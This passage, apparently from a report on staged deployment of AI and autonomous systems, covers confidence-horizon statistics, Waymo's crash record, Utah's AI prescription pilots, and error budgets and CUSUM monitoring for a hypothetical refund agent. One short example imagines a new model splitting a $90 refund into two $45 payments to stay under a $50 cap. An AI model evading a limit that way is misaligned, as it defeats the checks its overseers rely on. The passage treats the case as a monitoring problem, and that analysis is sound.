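| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% |

The forecast's lowest value is 94%. Very rare faults lower it only slightly because they probably won't cause a mishap in the planned tasks, and common faults lower it only slightly because they would probably have shown up already. After 1,000 clean tasks, the fault that lowers the forecast most is one that causes a mishap about once in 2,700 tasks. Such a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and has an 84% chance of appearing in the next 5,000 tasks.

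The formula can also run backwards, to find how confident a company has to be at the start. Bishop and colleagues give these values of P:

| Planned operation compared with past operation (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 times | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
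| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If a company plans 100 times as much operation as it has already completed, its safe record hardly helps, so it has to start almost as confident in the system's safety as it wants to be at the end. If it plans further operation equal to only 20% of its past operation, starting at 50% confidence is enough to reach 95%.

The retailer could use the horizon as a stage gate, a condition it sets in advance and must meet before widening the deployment. With a P of 90% and 95% confidence required, it can plan for each stage to cover three times as many refunds as it has processed so far. After 10,000 refunds without a mishap, it could allow 30,000 more, and if those also passed without a mishap, another 120,000.

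The 95% applies to each stage separately, so the retailer also has to consider the risk of the whole expansion. A system without a fault never has a mishap, so the risk over all the stages can't exceed 1 − P, or 10% here. But a company with a P of only 50% could expand by 20% at a time, be 95% confident at every stage, and still face up to a 50% risk of an eventual mishap. It should set a limit on the total risk before the first stage.

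### Why growth shortens the horizon

Managers plan in months, so they need to convert the confidence horizon from tasks into time. If the number of tasks per month stays the same and k is 5, a year without a mishap supports five more years of operation. If the number of tasks per month grows, the deployment reaches the end of its horizon sooner.

If a company adds the same number of vehicles to its fleet every month, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of the time t since the company began. The horizon ends when the total is k + 1 times what it is now, at time √(k + 1) × t, so the time left is (√(k + 1) − 1) × t. With a k of 5, this is 1.45 × t, so a year without a mishap supports about 17 more months, instead of the 60 it would support for a fleet of constant size. Adding twice as many vehicles every month from the beginning wouldn't change this ratio, because the past record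 would also contain twice as much operation.

If operation grows exponentially, the horizon stops getting longer. With a k of 5, it stays at about 2.6 times the doubling time. An AI service whose traffic doubles every two months would therefore always have a horizon of about five months, even after years without a mishap.

Faster expansion shortens the horizon immediately. Bishop and colleagues imagine five vehicles that operate for 24 months without a mishap in a restricted setting, such as a mine. With a k of 5, that record supports 120 more months with the same five vehicles. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Managers then have about five more months to react if they find a problem.

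### Using evidence from another setting

These calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. When a company widens a region, some of the new tasks won't, so it has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The roads are the same, but 9% of situations are difficult instead of 14%, so engineers have good reason to expect the car to do at least as well.

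In the paper's example, the engineers are 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season than in the old one, and 80% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations in each season. They want to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 situations in the new season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations from the old season can replace only about 120 from the new one.

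Safe driving in the old season is weak evidence of safety in the new one because there is still a 10% chance that the new season is more dangerous, in which case past success offers little reassurance. More driving in the old season can't remove that doubt, so its value as evidence levels off.

Zhao and colleagues show how much doubt about a new city can add to the testing a car needs. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers there. If engineers are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles in the second city, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

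The last figure seems absurd because it is higher than the 69 million the first city required. It is higher because engineers started with strong evidence that the car would be very safe in the first city, but they have only the comparison for the second. If the original evidence applies equally to both cities, they should use it for both.

The reasons for believing that a change is safe matter as much as the confidence in that belief. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, distinguish several such reasons. The strongest is that a company has added a safeguard that can only prevent failures. If the retailer adds a check that can block a refund but never issue one, any wrong payment that still gets through would also have got through before. Replacing the agent's model with a newer one is a weaker reason, because newer models are usually better but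 this one could be an exception.

A company can also make its tests harder than real use. Suppose a retailer's agent fails on 0.1% of easy refund requests and 2% of hard ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it will fail 1.05% of the time. If only a tenth of real requests are hard, its failure rate in use will be 0.29%. The test therefore overestimates the failure rate in use, as long as the retailer has correctly identified which requests are hard and the test requests resemble real ones.

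Without such tests, transfer methods help little with most expansions, because they depend on the new setting being no worse than the old one, and graduated deployment usually moves from easy conditions to harder ones. A retailer that starts with small refunds to long-standing customers can't assume that its agent will be equally reliable with large refunds to new accounts. The retailer can still use the old record for the original customers, but it needs new evidence for the new accounts.

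### Koopman's objection

Starting with a small deployment and expanding it because its record is clean is often called bootstrapping. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. The objection also covers phased software updates and "probably perfect" arguments, which start from the belief that a system probably has no dangerous fault. A summary of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that "safety testing" on public roads without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

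A short clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe. A car that killed someone every 10 million miles would be about nine times as dangerous as the average human driver, but it would have a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death. If the company then expanded the fleet, it would do so because the car had been lucky. Pedestrians and other drivers would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

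Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company tests each claim in the argument and corrects it as evidence comes in, instead of relying on the number of miles without a crash. Koopman and Wagner proposed a similar approach in 2020. The company tests as much as is practical and follows rigorous engineering methods before deployment, then investigates every incident afterward, including near misses. They consider a strong safety culture essential, because a company under pressure may otherwise release a poor system and promise to fix it later.

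Near misses speed up learning because they are much more common than accidents. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every crash, it can discover a weakness about 100 times sooner by studying the near misses. The retailer could similarly test its claim that the agent never pays a refund before checking the customer's identity. A single refund without the check disproves the claim, even if the money goes to the right person.

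The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Koopman and Wagner accept small pilots, provided the developer already has good reason to expect them to be safe. The confidence horizon also requires such a reason, since P has to come from evidence gathered before the system starts work. But Bishop and colleagues calculate how far a clean record can extend that initial confidence, while Koopman and Wagner emphasise finding out whether the reasons for it are true.

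A safety case doesn't remove the early risk either, because the case itself may be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the example of a system whose engineers claim a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per use. They are 99% confident in the claim, but if they are wrong, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The overall risk could then be about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a lower failure rate wouldn't help unless it also reduced the doubt.

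Koopman's *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) notes that a standard definition of a safety case covers safety "in a given operating environment", but autonomous systems work in environments that change and that nobody can fully define.

### What the method's authors concede

Bishop and colleagues accept that their formula suits only some systems. They consider a substantial P plausible for a vehicle with a limited task in a controlled place, or for a simple safety monitor that brakes for obstacles, but not for the complete driving software of a car on public roads. For that software, the formula is useful only as an approximation for a short early period. An AI agent built on a language model is more like the car's complete software, so the retailer could apply the formula to its $50 cap but not to the agent's judgement about who deserves a refund.

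Instead of assuming that the system is perfect, a company can assume that its failure rate is very low. But if it starts by assuming a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the cautious version of the method will never support a lower rate, even after a billion tasks without a failure. To justify a lower rate, the company has to gather other evidence in parallel, such as more simulations or proofs about parts of the software.

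Under the basic formula, a single mishap proves that the system has a fault, so P and the guaranteed chance of getting through the next stage both fall to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a serious warning. The formula is less useful for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if its cars are safer than human drivers. After many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate, but the formula doesn't cover the period between the first accident and that point.

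The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Summer driving isn't a fair sample of winter driving, and one test car can't visit every place where the future fleet will operate. Frequent updates also change the system, so a company can't simply add an old version's record to a new one's unless it can show that the new version is no less safe.

This applies even to the retailer's cap. Suppose the software limits each payment to $50, and a new model starts splitting a $90 refund into two payments of $45. The cap works as before, but the old record contains no such cases. To keep using that record, the retailer would have to limit the total refunded on each order and then test the new limit.

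In a later presentation, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommended strict monitoring and backup arguments, which support more modest claims with greater confidence. For example, the retailer could try to show that its agent never pays more than $50 on an order. As a backup, it could show that even if the $50 cap fails, the agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day, because the bank account it uses holds no more than that.

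## Staged expansion in driving and medicine

Waymo's robotaxis and Utah's trials of AI prescribing are both examples of expanding, step by step, where an AI system may act. Waymo has a long safety record but doesn't publish the thresholds it must meet before expanding to a new city. Utah has published its criteria for moving to each new stage, but its trials have included too few patients to reveal much about rare errors.

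### How Waymo expanded

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It then expanded to the denser streets of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and to Austin and Atlanta in 2025. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Within each city, Waymo first reduces supervision, then admits more customers, then enlarges the service area. San Diego went through all three steps in four months of 2026. In July, Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars there (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). In August, it received permission to offer rides (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). In September, it began admitting people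 who had signed up. On October 14, it announced that anyone could hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Removing the supervisor is the riskiest of these steps. A supervisor can take the wheel before an error causes a crash, but a remote worker can usually only respond to the car's requests for information. Waymo removes the supervisor before it opens the service to the general public, which exposes fewer passengers if the step is a mistake but doesn't protect pedestrians or other drivers.

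Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, five years after its first driverless service. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but crashes there happen at higher speeds, and stopping in a traffic lane when something goes wrong is much less safe.

Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, but in September it opened in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. A confidence horizon calculated from the company's existing miles would not cover a Denver winter.

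Waymo decides whether each software release is ready by checking it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It also maintains a safety case. It uses its crash statistics to check those decisions afterwards rather than to make them, which is sensible because a decision based on crashes would require crashes to happen first. But it means that outsiders can't look up the standard Waymo had to meet in San Diego before it removed the supervisors from its cars.

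### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and the confidence intervals are calculated as if the human figures were exact.

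| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The advantage varies a great deal by type of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

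| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

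Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so these include cases where a human driver ran into a robotaxi. But a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly may be partly at fault, and the counts don't distinguish those crashes from ones caused by the human driver alone.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo staff. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles.

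Some of Waymo's choices could favour it. The company raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and the right adjustment may differ between cities. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, so the count of three serious crashes could rise to four or five as reports arrive.

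Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. This also complicates the comparison with human drivers, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be injured. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

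The advantage has also lasted as the service grew. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. The study covered only 7.14 million miles to October 2023, so its result rested on about three crashes. The method and the mix of cities have changed since, but a reduction of 82% after 38 times the distance is strong evidence that Waymo's early results weren't luck.

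### What the record shows about single cities

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so luck is a very unlikely explanation there.

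An independent study reached the same overall conclusion with a smaller effect. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles (1.28 per million miles versus 4.06).

The two analyses give different results for individual cities. The institute found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported that Austin was an exception to the overall result. In Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%,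 and Austin has a reduction of 84%.

Both analyses could be right, because they cover different miles and Waymo's headline figures leave out minor crashes. Waymo's human benchmark also differs by city, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix, so its cars could crash more often in San Francisco and still show a larger reduction there. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but it would be unwise to choose the next city based on either ranking.

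Nobody can make a similar comparison for Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

### Why 271 million miles can't settle the question of deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national death rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles of human driving. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles calculated earlier.

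At least two people have died in such crashes, though the robotaxi doesn't appear to have caused either death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Counting both deaths raises the upper bound on Waymo's death rate to about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. Waymo would have to reach a total of about 580 million miles without a third death to bring the bound down to the human rate.

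Leaving out the two deaths because others were to blame would require leaving out of the human rate any deaths in crashes where the driver was merely hit, which would lower that rate too. The national rate is a rough guide in any case, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Other evidence suggests that Waymo does reduce deaths. Its cars have had 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries instead of an expected 58. In a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation, and reconstructing crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

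### Recalls, school buses and stopped cars

Waymo recalled its software at least four times between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

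Waymo's first recall came after two of its robotaxis hit the same towed truck within minutes of each other. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake so close together, but the robotaxis ran the same software. Shared software also makes repair quick, since one update corrects every car.

The school bus problem proved harder to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and by the time of the recall Austin's school district had counted at least 19 illegal passes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading children. Waymo declined and relied on software updates. A month after the recall, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer (the incident described earlier).

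The district was asking Waymo to narrow its operating region by limiting its hours. Waymo would have lost some rides, but children would have been protected whether or not the update worked. Since a child's death can't be undone, the district had the better argument until Waymo could show that the update worked.

Those passes did not affect the crash comparison, because the cars hit nobody. The stoppages during San Francisco's power cut did not affect it either, because the comparison counts a stopped car only if something collides with it. Waymo has since changed how its cars request help during an outage, but it has also kept expanding, so the same fault would now affect more people. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

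### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to waive particular rules for limited trials. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such a waiver, the first of its kind in the United States. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal costs the patient $4.

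The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the limits on the AI, which can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances. It must ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients must still see a physician at regular intervals.

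*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, physicians review 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes to a pharmacy. In the second, they review the next 1,000 afterwards. In the third, the AI works alone while physicians check random samples. The state also requires "consistent safety" before each new phase, so passing 250 cases isn't supposed to be enough by itself.

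After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

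Evidence accumulates slowly. According to later figures that journalists obtained from the state, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. It handled a minority of cases, like the hospital AI that signs off only the X-rays it is confident about. Even with 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 each.

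Doctronic says its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. The state is now checking these results with ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If the physicians reviewed 600 renewals, that is about 2%, and the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. If they reviewed fewer, the rate is higher. Those 13 cases deserve more attention than the 97% agreement rate, although a safety concern isn't the same as an injury.

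### The physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it from the news, and none of the five AI specialists who oversaw it was a doctor (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The state refused, replying that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. It offered to let the board examine the data and comment on future pilots. Its reply addressed the concern about patients that month, but the board also worried about what would happen once the AI worked alone. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) made the same objection, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

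Physicians also object that a refill is a chance to notice changes in a patient's health. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, says he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Some drugs on the list require blood tests, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues found no public evidence that the AI had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient whose potassium has risen dangerously may feel well, so even honest answers to every question may not reveal the problem.

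In May, Utah considered whether to require access to patients' records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a doctor at an online clinic may not see a patient's records either, but a patient with a regular family doctor would be giving up a doctor who does see them.

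Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms may make those remedies hard to use.

### New prescriptions for acne

Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

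Nolla Health's acne pilot lets an AI issue a patient's first prescription, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

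Nolla's terms protect patients better than Doctronic's do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla had to submit those terms for review before launch. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement.

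### What Utah's gates can detect

The table applies the rule of three to each gate, assuming that physicians find no harmful errors. The last column gives the chance that an AI that harms one patient in 1,000 would pass the gate with no harmful errors found.

| Gate | Cases | Upper bound on harmful errors (95% confidence) | Chance that the 1-in-1,000 AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 | 3% | 90% |
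| Doctronic, approval beforehand, per group | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Nolla, end of review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| Doctronic, end of review afterwards, per group | 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

The gates are good at catching common errors. An AI that harmed one patient in 20 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through Nolla's first 100 patients. But an AI that harmed one in 1,000 would probably pass both of Nolla's gates and then harm about 100 of its next 100,000 patients.

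The true bounds are higher if the reviewing physicians overlook errors. A physician who sees only the patient's answers would miss the same symptomless rise in potassium that the AI would miss.

Doctronic's groups could also let an AI pass the gate by handling easy medicines well while making frequent mistakes with a harder one. Suppose a group contains 20 medicines that patients request equally often. The first 250 requests would include about 12 for each medicine. If the AI made no errors on those requests, the upper bound on its average error rate for the group would be 1.2%, but the bound for any one medicine would be above 20%.

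Weekly samples would miss most rare errors. If Nolla treated 200 new patients a week and a physician checked 20 of them, an AI that made a harmful error with 1 in 1,000 patients would make about ten such errors a year, and the physician would see about one. Sampling would be much better at detecting sudden changes, such as a faulty update that makes one prescription in ten wrong.

The main protection against rare errors therefore has to be limiting which drugs the AI can prescribe. If an acne cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually stop using it and recover. Isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that Nolla's AI can't prescribe, can cause severe birth defects, and a 500-patient gate is too small to show that an AI prescribes it safely. Creams can also cause harm, since some are unsuitable during pregnancy and a rash treated as acne may be something else, but most mistakes with them can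 be corrected in time.

By this standard, Utah's second step, starting new treatments, may be safer than its first, renewing old ones, because a wrong renewal of a heart drug can do lasting damage before anyone notices. This is a risk even though a doctor once chose the drug and the patient has tolerated it. The state could put drugs that need blood tests in a separate category and require a recent result before each renewal. Refusing a renewal can also do harm if the patient then runs out of medicine, so that category would need a physician who can answer quickly.

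### What the programmes share and where they differ

Both programmes gather new evidence each time they expand. Waymo puts supervisors back in its cars when it starts in a new city, and Utah has physicians check the first 250 requests in each new group of medicines. Both then reduce supervision within that city or group. In the final stage, both depend on the system to detect when it needs a person. A missing laboratory result and a misread school bus are similar problems because the system may fail to do this in either case.

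Waymo can apply more of its record to new settings than an AI that renews prescriptions can. Cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in San Diego are much like those in Los Angeles, though snow and freeways are different enough to need their own evidence. A good record with asthma inhalers is weak evidence that an AI can safely renew a heart drug, because the dangerous errors depend on the drug.

Failures are also easier to count in driving than in medicine. A crash leaves damage, and the law requires Waymo to report it. A patient who takes the wrong dose for three months may blame her symptoms on age, and Doctronic might never hear about it. Utah's report of "no serious incidents" is therefore much weaker evidence than a similar statement about crashes would be, even apart from the difference between 600 renewals and 271 million miles.

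Doctronic's patients ask for the service, although they may not understand what information the AI lacks. A child getting off a school bus never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi, so regulators have a stronger reason to demand evidence from Waymo in advance. Yet of the two, only Utah has published numerical thresholds. Waymo could publish its thresholds for removing supervisors in a city, and Utah could require enough cases for each high-risk drug to make its thresholds meaningful.

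## Narrowing or withdrawing a deployment

A region that was safe for the retailer's agent in March may not be safe in September. Customers change, the vendor updates the model, and experienced clerks leave. The retailer therefore needs a plan for taking work away from the agent, written before the first bad month, because a manager who has just reported the savings will be tempted to explain that month away.

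The plan should name the signals to watch, the level that triggers action, the person who decides and the fallback. For refunds, it might look like this:

| Signal | Trigger | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds found by the nightly check | Twice the accepted rate | Shift supervisor | The cap falls from $50 to $20 |
| Backlog of repairs | Two days' work | Nobody, the software acts | The agent takes half as many cases |
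| A failure that staff couldn't repair in time | One | Head of customer service | The agent drafts refunds and a clerk approves them |
| A payment above the cap | One | Nobody, the software acts | Clerks take over all refunds |

Narrowing a deployment should be easier than widening it. A supervisor should be able to lower the cap on an agent's cases on their own at any hour, but restoring it should require a manager's approval and new evidence. The change should also fit the fault. Halving the number of refund cases an agent handles helps if the team correcting its mistakes is overloaded, but the agent will still get the same share of refunds wrong.

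A company may also narrow a region because it knows too little about how the system performs there. In the driving-image tests described earlier, Herd and colleagues call for a better model where the detector is known to perform badly, and for more testing where there is too little data. They would accept restricting the detector's use in fog at dawn or dusk until someone has collected that data.

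### Error budgets

Software companies use error budgets to decide when to stop changing a service. They set a reliability target, such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly, and the error budget is the 0.1% that may fail. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) applies Google's version to a mobile game. If the game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the developers must halt all releases, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service is back within its target.

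Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a freeze removes the most common cause. The policy also requires an investigation whenever a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. How quickly the budget is used matters as well as the total. If 1% of requests start to fail, the game will use up four weeks' budget in less than three days.

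A freeze leaves the existing service running, so it may not be enough for the retailer, whose agent can start failing without a new release because customers have changed. If failures stay above the target after a freeze, the retailer also has to narrow the region.

Thurgood lets developers keep working on new features when the fault lies elsewhere, such as in the company's network. This is a fair way to divide programmers' time, but the retailer should still count those failures when it decides what the agent may do, because a wrong refund affects the customer the same way whatever caused it.

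### A separate budget for permanent failures

According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, error budgets are based on the observation that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. When those fail, there may be no time to repair the harm.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000,000 tasks in four weeks and fails on 400, of which staff repair 360 in time. If the retailer accepts at most four unrecovered failures in that period, the other 40 are ten times its limit. A retailer that tracked only a budget of 1,000 total failures might still expand the deployment, because it would have used only 40% of that budget. A single budget for all failures can also show an improvement while permanent harm grows, as when total failures fall from 900 to 400 but unrecovered ones rise from 4 to 40.

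The budget for permanent failures should also cover a longer period. In Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a freeze ends when the service has room in its budget again or when the month resets. Services with targets above 99.99% use quarterly budgets, because those targets allow so little downtime. A monthly reset makes sense for a game that was offline for an hour, but not for a failure that destroyed a trader's business, because her loss continues after the reset.

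A budget of one permanent failure a year gives no warning, because the first failure uses it up. The retailer can instead watch for near misses, such as accounts that staff reopen in the last three days before the data disappears. If these rise from 2 a month to 12, r is probably about to fall, even though nobody has yet permanently lost an account.

### How long it takes to notice a change

Some failures will occur even when nothing has changed, so the retailer needs a way to tell a real rise in the failure rate from chance. One widely used method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success.

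Suppose the agent normally fails on 0.1% of refunds. The retailer keeps a score that rises by 1 point with each failure and falls by 0.002 with each refund, but never goes below zero. At the normal failure rate, 1,000 refunds add about 1 point and subtract 2, so the score tends to stay near zero. If the failure rate rises to 0.5%, 1,000 refunds add about 5 points and subtract 2. An alarm set at 4 points will then go off after about 1,300 refunds on average.

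For rarer failures, the retailer can subtract proportionally less. The table shows average times for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, starting from a score of zero.

| Normal failure rate | Time to detect a fivefold rise | Time to detect a doubling | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 days | 9 days | 6 months |
| 0.01% | 13 days | 3 months | 5 years |
| 0.001% | 4 months | 2.6 years | 49 years |

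In every row, the alarm for a fivefold rise comes after about seven failures. The retailer can tolerate seven wrong refunds, but seven permanent failures may be more than it would accept in several years. It therefore has to investigate the first permanent failure rather than wait for a statistical alarm.

A more sensitive alarm helps somewhat. If the retailer lowers the threshold in the last row from 4 points to 2, it will take about 68 days to detect a fivefold rise, but it will have a false alarm every three or four years. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the method by the consequences of false alarms and of late detection. For legal demands, a false alarm causes a few days' delay, so the retailer should accept many of them.

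These times assume that someone notices each failure at once and that failures occur independently. But failures often come in clusters, which cause more false alarms. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Its cars seemed to improve by about 2% a month, but the researchers couldn't distinguish that trend from no change once they allowed for the extra variation. The retailer should first test its alarm on past records to see how often it would have gone off falsely.

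### Updating a safety case during operation

A long record of good performance can hide a new problem. Suppose a detector finds 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones (95.7%) in testing, then misses five of the next ten near a construction site. The combined rate falls only to 95.5%, but missing half the cones there is an emergency.

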